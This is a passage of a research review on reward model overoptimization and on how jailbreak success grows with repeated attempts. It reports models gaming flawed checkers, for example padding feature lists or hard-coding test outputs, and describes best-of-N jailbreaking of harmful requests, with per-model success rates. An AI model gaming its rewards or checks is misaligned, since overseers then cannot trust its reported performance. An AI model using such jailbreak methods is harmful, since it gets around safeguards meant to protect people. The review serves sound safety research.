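The two ceilings explain why the gold reward rises and why it might level off, but not why it falls, because a ceiling only limits how high the reward can go. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the ceiling is reachable would never cause a fall. It scores each answer at its average gold reward given the comparisons, so a model that picks higher-scoring answers gets higher gold rewards on average, however hard it optimizes. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about some of the answers it rates highly.

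As n grows, best-of-n selects answers from ever higher percentiles of the proxy's ranking. What happens to the gold reward therefore depends on whether g(u), the average gold reward of answers at percentile u, turns down near the top. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares such a downturn to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. By the paper's main theorem, the gold reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

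The theorem is stated for any bounded gold reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the gold reward is 0 below the 90th percentile of the proxy, 1 from the 90th to the 99.9th, 0 from there to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. The average gold reward is then 0.10 for a single draw, 0.95 for the best of 50, 0.06 for the best of 5,000 and almost 1 for the best of a million, so the curve has two turning points. The theorem holds if g, the gold reward at each proxy percentile, has at most one turning point. That may often be true of averages over many prompts, but a developer can't assume it.

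### Noise, and errors outside the training data

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of failure in which optimizing a measure breaks its link to a goal. In the simplest, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest measurements selects partly for high noise.

Gao and colleagues give the formula for this case. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and Gaussian, the expected gold reward of an answer rises by

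Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

for each extra point of proxy reward. With equal variances, the factor is one half. Take a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best of 100 answers then scores 3.55 above average on the proxy, and its gold reward is on average 1.77 above. Half of the apparent gain is real. Choosing by gold reward directly would have given 2.51, so the noise also costs the user about 30% of the gain that was available.

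The gold reward keeps rising at half the rate of the proxy, however many answers the model draws. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this kind of gap between proxy and gold reward as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount it accordingly. Gao and colleagues see it in the difference between the initial slopes of their proxy and gold curves.

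"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the fall comes mostly from extremal effects, where optimization pushes answers into a region in which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The measure may be a simplification that is accurate enough only in ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relation may change beyond some point, as the relation between wind speed and an instrument's reading does when the wind exceeds the instrument's range.

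A learned preference for longer answers is one example, since extra length helps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments, optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

A small calculation shows how such an error can produce the curve they fitted. Let x be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that lengths follow a bell curve. The proxy reward is x. The true reward is x − 0.2x², which rises until x = 2.5 and then falls. Fewer than 1% of the initial model's answers are that long, and among its answers the proxy has a correlation of 0.96 with the true reward, so it would look excellent in testing. Now optimize the proxy in the most efficient way, which moves the average length up to √2·d without changing the spread. The gain in true reward is

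√2·d − 0.4d² = d(1.41 − 0.4d),

which is the best-of-n formula with α = 1.41 and β = 0.4. The true reward peaks at 3.1 nats, roughly the distance of best-of-60, and the gain is gone at 12.5 nats.

The example shows that an extremal error is enough to produce the fitted curve, but not that one produced it in the experiments. It also doesn't explain the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula. It fits the finding that β falls as the reward model grows, if larger reward models capture more of the curvature and leave a smaller error at the extremes.

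A proxy can also fail at the extremes because it leaves something out. Gao and colleagues point to a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that produces very similar curves. In that model, people care about several features that share a limited resource, and the proxy covers only some of them. The optimizer eventually reduces the features that the proxy omits to increase the ones it includes.

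Causal effects occur when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who drills test-taking technique raises scores without improving what the scores are meant to track. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. Adversarial effects involve another agent with its own aims. In a story about colonial India, for example, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

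The gold reward also falls under best-of-n, which helps narrow down the cause. Best-of-n only selects among answers written by the unchanged initial model. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal effects require an intervention, so they can't arise there. The initial model was also never trained against the proxy, so it had no chance to learn to manipulate it. Well-behaved noise can't make the gold reward fall, so the remaining explanations are extremal errors or noise that is not well behaved.

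### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth and financial returns are standard examples. A Gaussian is light-tailed, so its extreme values are very rare.

An earlier forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), explains why this matters when the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error. If both are Gaussian, the most likely way to get a very high total is a moderately high value of each, because extreme values of either are disproportionately rare. If both are heavy-tailed, the most likely way is one enormous value and one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous value will almost always be the error. As selection gets stricter, the true reward of the selected answers rises at first, then falls back to the average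 for unselected answers.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the argument to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They prove by construction that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial model, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small D.

For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is x^(−3) when x is large. A policy copies the initial model, except that one in 100,000 of its answers has an error above a million. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The initial model would give such an answer with a probability of 10^(−18), so the KL distance is about 10^(−5) · log(10^13), or 0.0003 nats. If the error were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 50 nats. Making the answers rarer and their errors proportionally larger keeps the gain at 10 while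 the KL distance approaches zero.

The policy gains almost no true reward. If the true reward is Gaussian, the ceiling σ√(2D) limits the improvement to 0.024 standard deviations at 0.0003 nats. Developers usually take a small KL distance as reassurance that a model hasn't become worse, but here it also means that the model can't have improved much. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that preceded the paper, points out that the problem would also be hard to spot, because the policy behaves like the initial model nearly all the time.

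One forum reader objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart", arguing that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that alignment training that achieves nothing is a bad outcome for a developer who relies on it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when overoptimization is useless and strong when it does harm, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one applies.

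Kwa and colleagues show that the harmful policies exist, but not that training would produce them. In their forum post, they also suggest either limiting the reward to a fixed range or capping how much more probable any answer may become. A related remedy replaces KL distance with chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability far more than KL does. For the policy in the example, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million.

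Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by examining two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences also found no extreme scores. The best sequence scored 2.2, against an ordinary average of 0.3. The chatbot was so unlikely to write it that making it do so 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL distance and raise the average score by about 0.02.

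This is decent evidence that the two reward models did not have heavy-tailed errors, at least on text a language model might plausibly write. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of reward. The forum post suggests that heavy tails are more likely when the reward depends on open-ended real-world outcomes, such as an agent's profits, or when the agent can exploit a bug in a physics simulator to get values thousands of times larger than normal. A reward that only records whether the agent passed a test is bounded, so this particular failure cannot occur.

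Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Reward models appear to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, or a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors are not independent of the true reward, and that the answers the proxy overrates most tend to have features people dislike. A forum review of the earlier post had similarly objected that a proxy typically fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, so its errors are not independent noise.

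Even a harmless-looking dependence can spoil the result. Suppose the true reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, a fifth of every extra point of proxy reward is real, without limit. Now remove the error for all answers whose true reward is more than 1 away from the average. The proxy has become more accurate, but it is now much worse to optimize. A proxy score of 8 could come from an answer with a true reward of 8, which is fantastically rare, or from a mediocre answer with an error of 7 or more, which is merely very rare. Strict selection finds almost only mediocre answers, and their true reward never averages more than about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because answers with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.)

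When the gold reward will start to fall therefore depends on how good the overrated answers are, as well as on the size of the reward model's errors and their tails. Kwa and colleagues name this as a question for further research. For now, developers have to estimate β by fitting a curve.

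## Does the curve hold for other training methods and real training runs?

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe two ways of optimizing against a separate reward model. Many developers now use methods that don't train one, but these methods also overoptimize.

### Training without a reward model

The best known of them is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the fact that RLHF with a KL penalty has a known best solution. If c is the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy gives answer y a probability q(y) proportional to p(y)·e^(r(y)/c), where p(y) is the initial model's probability and r(y) is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

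r(y) = c · log( q(y) / p(y) ) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. DPO uses this expression as the score and trains the language model to predict which answer people preferred, so the language model also serves as the reward model.

If the penalty strength c is 0.1, the model must raise the odds of the preferred answer relative to the other by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, to predict a 73% preference (a one-point lead). With c = 0.5 the factor is only 7.4, so a weaker penalty lets the model move much further from its starting point.

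In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as D grew. With weak penalties, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

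These win rates support using d instead of D on the horizontal axis, but they don't distinguish the reinforcement learning formula from the best-of-n formula. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in D, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

The smallest model drifted furthest, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered, but the results are compatible because a bigger DPO model is also a bigger reward model, and bigger reward models delayed the peak in the earlier experiments. The new results give little support to their hypothesis that test loss predicts robustness. Under DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy in predicting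 preferences was closely related to the win rate. Under IPO the relation was weak and came entirely from differences in model size.

Answer length is an obvious possible cause of the decline, since models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the trade-off between D and win rate, but the decline remained and may have worsened.

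The decline occurs even though DPO never generates answers during training and so never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar text. Its weakness is that the comparisons constrain only the answers that appear in them. Suppose a model starts out giving answers A and B equally often, people split evenly between the two, and no comparison includes C. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B stay equally likely, whether the model gives each of them half the time or almost always gives C. In a small simulated decision problem, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

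### What a judge's win rate leaves out

A win rate measures how often an answer is better, but not by how much. If training improves 90 answers in 100 by 0.1 points each and makes the other ten worse by 5 points each, the average reward falls by 0.41 points, even though the new answers win 90% of comparisons with the old ones. A win-rate curve used as a proxy for the reward curve can therefore peak later than the reward curve does.

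Win rates must also lie between 0% and 100%, whereas the formula falls without limit as d grows, so the fitted constants can't be compared with those from the gold-reward experiments. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell which of several similar curves fits best.

Part of a decline here could also come from GPT-4 judging responses differently than people do, because people made the comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results. In the earlier experiments, the gold reward model had labeled all the comparisons, so any gap came from the proxy.

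An advantage of using a general-purpose language model as the judge is that it is independent of the proxies' training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the same policies with such a model and with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. The language model detected more overoptimization, and a judge trained on the same data probably shares some of the proxies' mistakes.

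A single judge is also easy to doubt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three judge it met. The paper still treats the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

If one reward model overrates an answer, another trained with a different random seed may not. Reward-model ensembles therefore score each answer with several models and combine the scores. The simplest rule is to average them. Pessimistic rules lower an answer's score when the models disagree, for example by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

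In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in a setup much like Gao and colleagues'. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

For best-of-n, the gold reward did not fall under either pessimistic rule, even at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), so any peak lies beyond the range tested. Under these rules, it ended about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging did nearly as well with clean labels but still overoptimized with noisy ones.

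Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced the fall in gold reward but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented the fall over 3,000 training steps, with no visible loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The penalized runs may have settled before reaching their peak, so this result doesn't show that the peak is gone.

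Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results using real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, so they were less useful for detecting each other's errors.

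For best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models gave a win rate of 85.3% over the initial policy. An ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run gave 87.3%, and one whose members came from five different pretraining runs gave 90%. Combining the members' scores pessimistically worked little better than averaging them. Under reinforcement learning, the larger evaluator's reward still fell in many runs. This was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles from different pretraining runs, where it happened only with the smallest reward models.

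The remaining failures were errors that every member shared. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were formatted as lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. No member gave these outputs low scores, so there was no disagreement for a pessimistic rule to penalize.

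A standard formula shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Five ensemble members with independent errors cut the variance to a fifth, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6 of its original size, and no number of members can get it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is ideal for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

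Different kinds of labeling error probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues added random label noise, which averaging removes. Human raters also have consistent biases, which every reward model trained on their choices can learn.

Ensembles are starting to need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers did about as well under PPO as three separate models.

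### Retraining during the run

Retraining can correct shared errors, because the new comparisons include answers that the old reward model overrated. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gold reward in the first round collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial model each round kept a positive gold reward at the same distances.

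Some of this improvement came from having more data, since the best variant trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far. But fresh comparisons also helped without an increase in data, because a variant that used only the latest ones, and so had no more data than the first round, still improved a great deal. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the newest one.

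Retraining raised the peak and delayed the fall, but some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every variant. A stopping point chosen for one setup may also not suit another. OpenAI's early runs began to decline at around 10 nats, while these policies were still doing well at 50 to 200.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Much recent reinforcement learning uses a program instead of a preference model to check each answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. The policy usually writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Researchers tend to measure the amount of optimization in these runs by training steps instead of KL distance.

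A checking program can have gaps too, and their effect is hard to measure without a perfect checker for comparison. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that has a perfect checker. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and names the features of the request that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models for 150 steps against flawed checkers and also scored every answer with the perfect one. The true score, given by the perfect checker, was 0.731 at the start.

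| Checker used in training | True score afterwards (one or two runs) |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the allow/block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks that the named features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last checker produced classic overoptimization. Naming extra features never makes an explanation insufficient, so the model padded its lists of features. In the first of the two runs, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The checker that looked only at the decision failed because it gave nearly every answer full marks from the start, which left nothing to reinforce in 137 of the 150 steps. The checker with outdated rules did no clear harm, because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right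 order.

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a law in which damage is roughly proportional to s·u. Damage is the true score lost relative to training with the perfect checker, s is the chance that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps that had anything to reinforce. The slope was 1.81 for checkers that overrate answers and 0.77 for those that underrate them. On a second software setup, overrating was still worse, but the slopes were only 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the difference without finding the right one. The law also doesn't describe how damage grows during training, since every run it covers had the same length.

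### Gradual and sudden failures

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, come closest to predicting a failure from training effort. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with planted loopholes. Depending on the version, the model could write its own test function and pass that, or hard-code the outputs for examples it had seen. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

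Their simulator tracks the probability that the model gives a correct answer, a hack, or anything else on each problem. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and adjusts them based on which answers earned a reward, including answers to other problems. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight new training recipes for a model with 4 billion. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3%, while the estimate from five real runs of each new recipe was off by 23.5%.

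The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all changed the onset of hacking, so the starting rate of hacking did not determine it. In real runs, problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that hacking depends on the course of training as well as on badly specified rewards.

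An example suggests why the starting rate can matter so little. If the odds of a hack begin at 1 in 1,000 and grow by 10% with every step, the hacking rate is about 1% after 25 steps, 11% after 50, 56% after 75 and 93% after 100. If the starting odds were doubled, each of these rates would arrive only about seven steps earlier. Although the odds grow steadily, someone watching the rate would see almost no change for a long time and then a rapid rise.

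Real runs are less regular, because training can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced one. If 1 in 1,000 answers is a hack, a group of 16 answers contains one 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that larger groups can make hacking start earlier.

Other failures are gradual. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward for a correct final label quickly stopped improving, while the model's explanations shrank steadily from about 250 words to fewer than 50. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, although a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

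Some outcomes depend on details of the optimizer. One run by Arunkumar and colleagues, using the checker that misread 15% of features, ended at a true score of 0.678. With the same checker but an earlier configuration that did not limit the size of each update, the true score collapsed to 0.083.

### No fitted law for production training

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a law relating training effort to the gap between proxy and true performance in a production run. The DPO study comes closest for human preferences because it used real labels and an outside judge. But its models were small, its fits cover a single summarization dataset, and DPO has no separate proxy score to compare with true performance. For checked rewards, the simulator forecasts how often a model hacks, but only on the same pool of problems and with loopholes the researchers planted.

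Evidence from frontier training is mostly qualitative. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behavior. These repairs are sensible, but they make a scaling law harder to fit because each one changes the reward.

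There may be no general law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted performance against computing power and argues against scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. That study concerns the score that training is meant to raise. The gap between a proxy and the true objective is likely to be even less regular, because it also depends on the flaws of the particular checker.

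## How does jailbreak success grow with repeated attempts?

An attacker who can't change a model can still repeat a harmful request. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses 99 times may comply on the hundredth. The attempt budget, N, measures the attacker's effort.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how quickly successful jailbreaks accumulate over repeated attempts. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and tried each one up to 10,000 times against leading models of 2024, using a new random variation of the request each time. GPT-4o graded the answers, and attempts at a request stopped at the first answer it flagged as harmful. The researchers checked every flagged answer by hand and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

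When the researchers asked each question once, unmodified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests (one of 159) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. After 100 varied attempts, the success rates were 41% and 11%, and after 10,000 they were 78% and 50%. The attack success rate reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore be almost any figure up to 78%, depending on the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that repetition alone raises the success rate of any attack on a model with random outputs.

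Some of the increase came from varying the requests rather than repeating them. Trying 500 random variations of each request jailbroke Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24% of the requests, about 3.5 times as many as repeating each request unchanged 500 times.

A large budget also magnifies grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers will flag at least one for 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated each request unchanged 100 times and measured a success rate of 100% by searching for stock refusal phrases, but about 42% by manual inspection. This is why Hughes and colleagues' manual check matters, though it caused a smaller problem.

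### The measured law

The success rates followed a power law of the form

−log ASR = a·N^(−b),

with a and b fitted separately for each model. If the law holds, every tenfold increase in attempts should divide −log ASR by the same factor, 10^b. The last two columns of this table give that factor, calculated from the published success rates:

| Model | ASR at N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Factor, 100 to 1,000 | Factor, 1,000 to 10,000 |
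|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 2.76 | 3.09 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 2.54 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 1.80 | 1.74 |

For four of the six models, the two factors are nearly equal, so a power law fits well over a hundredfold range. Success against GPT-4o mini grew somewhat faster than the law predicts. Success against Claude 3 Opus seemed to level off, but Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the manual check. When GPT-4o wrongly flagged an answer as a successful jailbreak, attempts at that request stopped, and the request counted as a failure even though a later attempt might have succeeded.

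Because the exponents are small, each further gain takes many more attempts. With b = 0.3, roughly the value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, halving −log ASR takes ten times as many attempts. The researchers estimate that their GPT-4o run cost about $9 for N = 100, with a success rate of 49%. Continuing to N = 10,000 brought the cost to $866 and raised the success rate by 39 percentage points.

When fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, the law predicted the ASR at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text requests. This is close enough to be useful to a developer who can run only a tenth as many attempts as an attacker, but the forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

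Part of the error came from requests that none of the first 1,000 attempts had broken. Hughes and colleagues resampled the recorded attempts many times to get a smooth average curve, and this procedure treats a request with no recorded success as unbreakable. When they gave those requests small chances of success instead, the error fell from 3.3 points to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 5.0 to 3.3 for GPT-4o. But the same correction made other forecasts far too high, by 26 points for requests presented to Gemini 1.5 Pro as images. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how hard the unbroken requests are to break, which the data don't show.

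### Why a power law is surprising

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a simple calculation seems to rule this curve out. Suppose each attempt at a certain request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^N.

The probability that every attempt fails decays exponentially with the number of attempts, not as a power law. With p = 1%, all 100 attempts fail 37% of the time, and all 1,000 attempts fail 0.004% of the time.

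(The variations don't change this. Some of them work better than others: when Hughes and colleagues reused successful prompts, they worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But each attempt draws a fresh variation, so p is simply the average over all of them.)

GPT-4o had an attack success rate (ASR) of 49% at 100 attempts. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, that chance would have to be 0.68%, and the ASR at 1,000 attempts would be 99.9%, but Hughes and colleagues measured 74%.

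Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the curve for each request separately and found the exponential fall that the formula predicts, even though the average over all requests followed a power law. These plots are weaker confirmation than they look, because the estimation method largely determines the shape of each curve. The standard method estimates success at every N from a single count of successes, and Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimate for one N then usually determines the estimates for all the others. Still, it is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each one starts a new conversation with a fresh random variation.

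### Averaging over easy and hard requests

Letting p differ between requests resolves the puzzle. The easy requests are jailbroken after few attempts, so the remaining ones are increasingly the hard ones, and the average failure rate falls more and more slowly.

The simplest case has p spread evenly between 0 and 1. To simulate one attempt, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and call the attempt a success if the number is below p. All N attempts fail if every number drawn is above p, which means that p is the smallest of N + 1 random numbers. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the smallest, so

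average failure rate = 1/(N + 1).

Integrating (1 − p)^N over p from 0 to 1 gives the same result, which for large N is a power law with exponent 1.

| Attempts so far | Requests still unbroken | Share of these that the next attempt breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column would be constant if all requests were equally hard to break. It falls because easier requests tend to be broken first, so the ones that survive are harder on average. Each request stays as hard to break as it was at the start, so its chance of surviving still shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

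There is decent evidence that the requests in the experiment differed in this way. Hughes and colleagues ranked them by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Rankings from repeated runs on GPT-4o mini correlated at only 0.78 and 0.86, so switching models changed the order only slightly more than rerunning the experiment did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found the same power law outside jailbreaks, in earlier data from small language models that made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 math problems. The exponent rose from 0.19 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.37 for one with 12 billion.

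### How the hardest requests set the exponent

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a request succeeds. After N attempts, a request with p = 10/N has almost certainly been jailbroken, while one with p = 0.1/N has about a 90% chance of not having been. The failure rate, meaning the share of requests not yet jailbroken after N attempts, is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. How it changes at large N depends only on how many requests have a very small p.

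Schaeffer and colleagues make this exact. Let f(p) be the density of p, which describes how the requests are spread over the possible values. For an even spread between 0 and 1, f(p) = 1 everywhere. Their theorem states that the power law holds at large N with exponent b if and only if the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. In symbols,

−log ASR ≈ a·N^(−b) for large N, if and only if f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) for small p,

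where the intercept is a = C·Γ(b) and Γ is the gamma function, a standard function that gives a fixed number for each b.

One direction takes only a few steps. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^N·f(p). When N is large, only small values of p contribute, and there (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Replacing f(p) with C·p^(b−1) and writing u = Np turns the integral into

C·N^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du,

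where u runs from zero to infinity. The remaining integral no longer contains N, and its value is Γ(b) by definition. A power law can thus come from nothing more than a weighted sum of exponentials.

Conversely, inferring the density from the curve requires mild conditions. The density must not oscillate wildly near zero, and no appreciable share of the requests can have p exactly equal to zero. If 1% of the requests were unbreakable, the failure rate would level off at 1% as attempts increased.

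The share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, where b is the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted b = 0.312 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since 10^(−0.312) is about one half, about half of the requests with p below any small value have p below a tenth of that value. All six exponents for text requests lie between 0.26 and 0.49. Because they are below 1, the density of p rises without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard requests are common.

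If a defense made every attempt at every request ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same ASR. The intercept a would rise, but the exponent b would stay the same. To lower b, a defense has to help proportionally more on the requests that are already hard. For example, a defense that squared every p, turning 10% into 1% and 1% into 0.01%, would halve b. In the 2024 data, the intercepts ranged from 2.6 to 6.3 and varied more between models than the exponents did.

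### Where the theorem applies

The theorem describes the failure rate, 1 − ASR, while the measured law describes −log ASR. The two are close only when the ASR is near 1:

| ASR | Failure rate | −log ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 11% | 0.89 | 2.21 |

Much of the measured data lies outside that range. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached an ASR of only 50% after 10,000 attempts. Even for GPT-4o, the failure rate did not yet follow a power law. It fell by a factor of 1.98 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and by 2.26 between 1,000 and 10,000, while −log ASR fell by nearly the same factor both times. The theorem explains the slope the line should eventually reach, but not why the line was already straight at 100 attempts. That must depend on the shape of the whole distribution of p, not just its lower end.

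Schaeffer and colleagues fit the whole distribution of single-attempt success rates, using a family of curves with three constants. One constant caps the highest success rate, because even the easiest requests often succeeded on only 1% to 10% of single attempts. The fit looks good, but with three constants and 159 requests, many other shapes could also fit. Hughes and colleagues describe the number of attempts before the first success as roughly log-uniform, which would mean that each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about as many new requests as the last. If that were exactly true, the fall would eventually be exponential instead of following a power law.

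### The Llama 3 8B exception

One model, Meta's small open Llama 3 8B, did not follow the law, because its −log ASR fell faster than any power law. If the theorem is right, this model should lack the accumulation of requests with p near zero.

If the hardest requests are removed from the even spread, so that p runs from 1% to 100% instead of from zero, the failure rate after 10 attempts is 8.2%, close to the original 9.1%. After 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.000004% instead of 0.1%. The curve looks like a power law until the attacker has made enough attempts to break even the hardest remaining requests, and then it drops exponentially.

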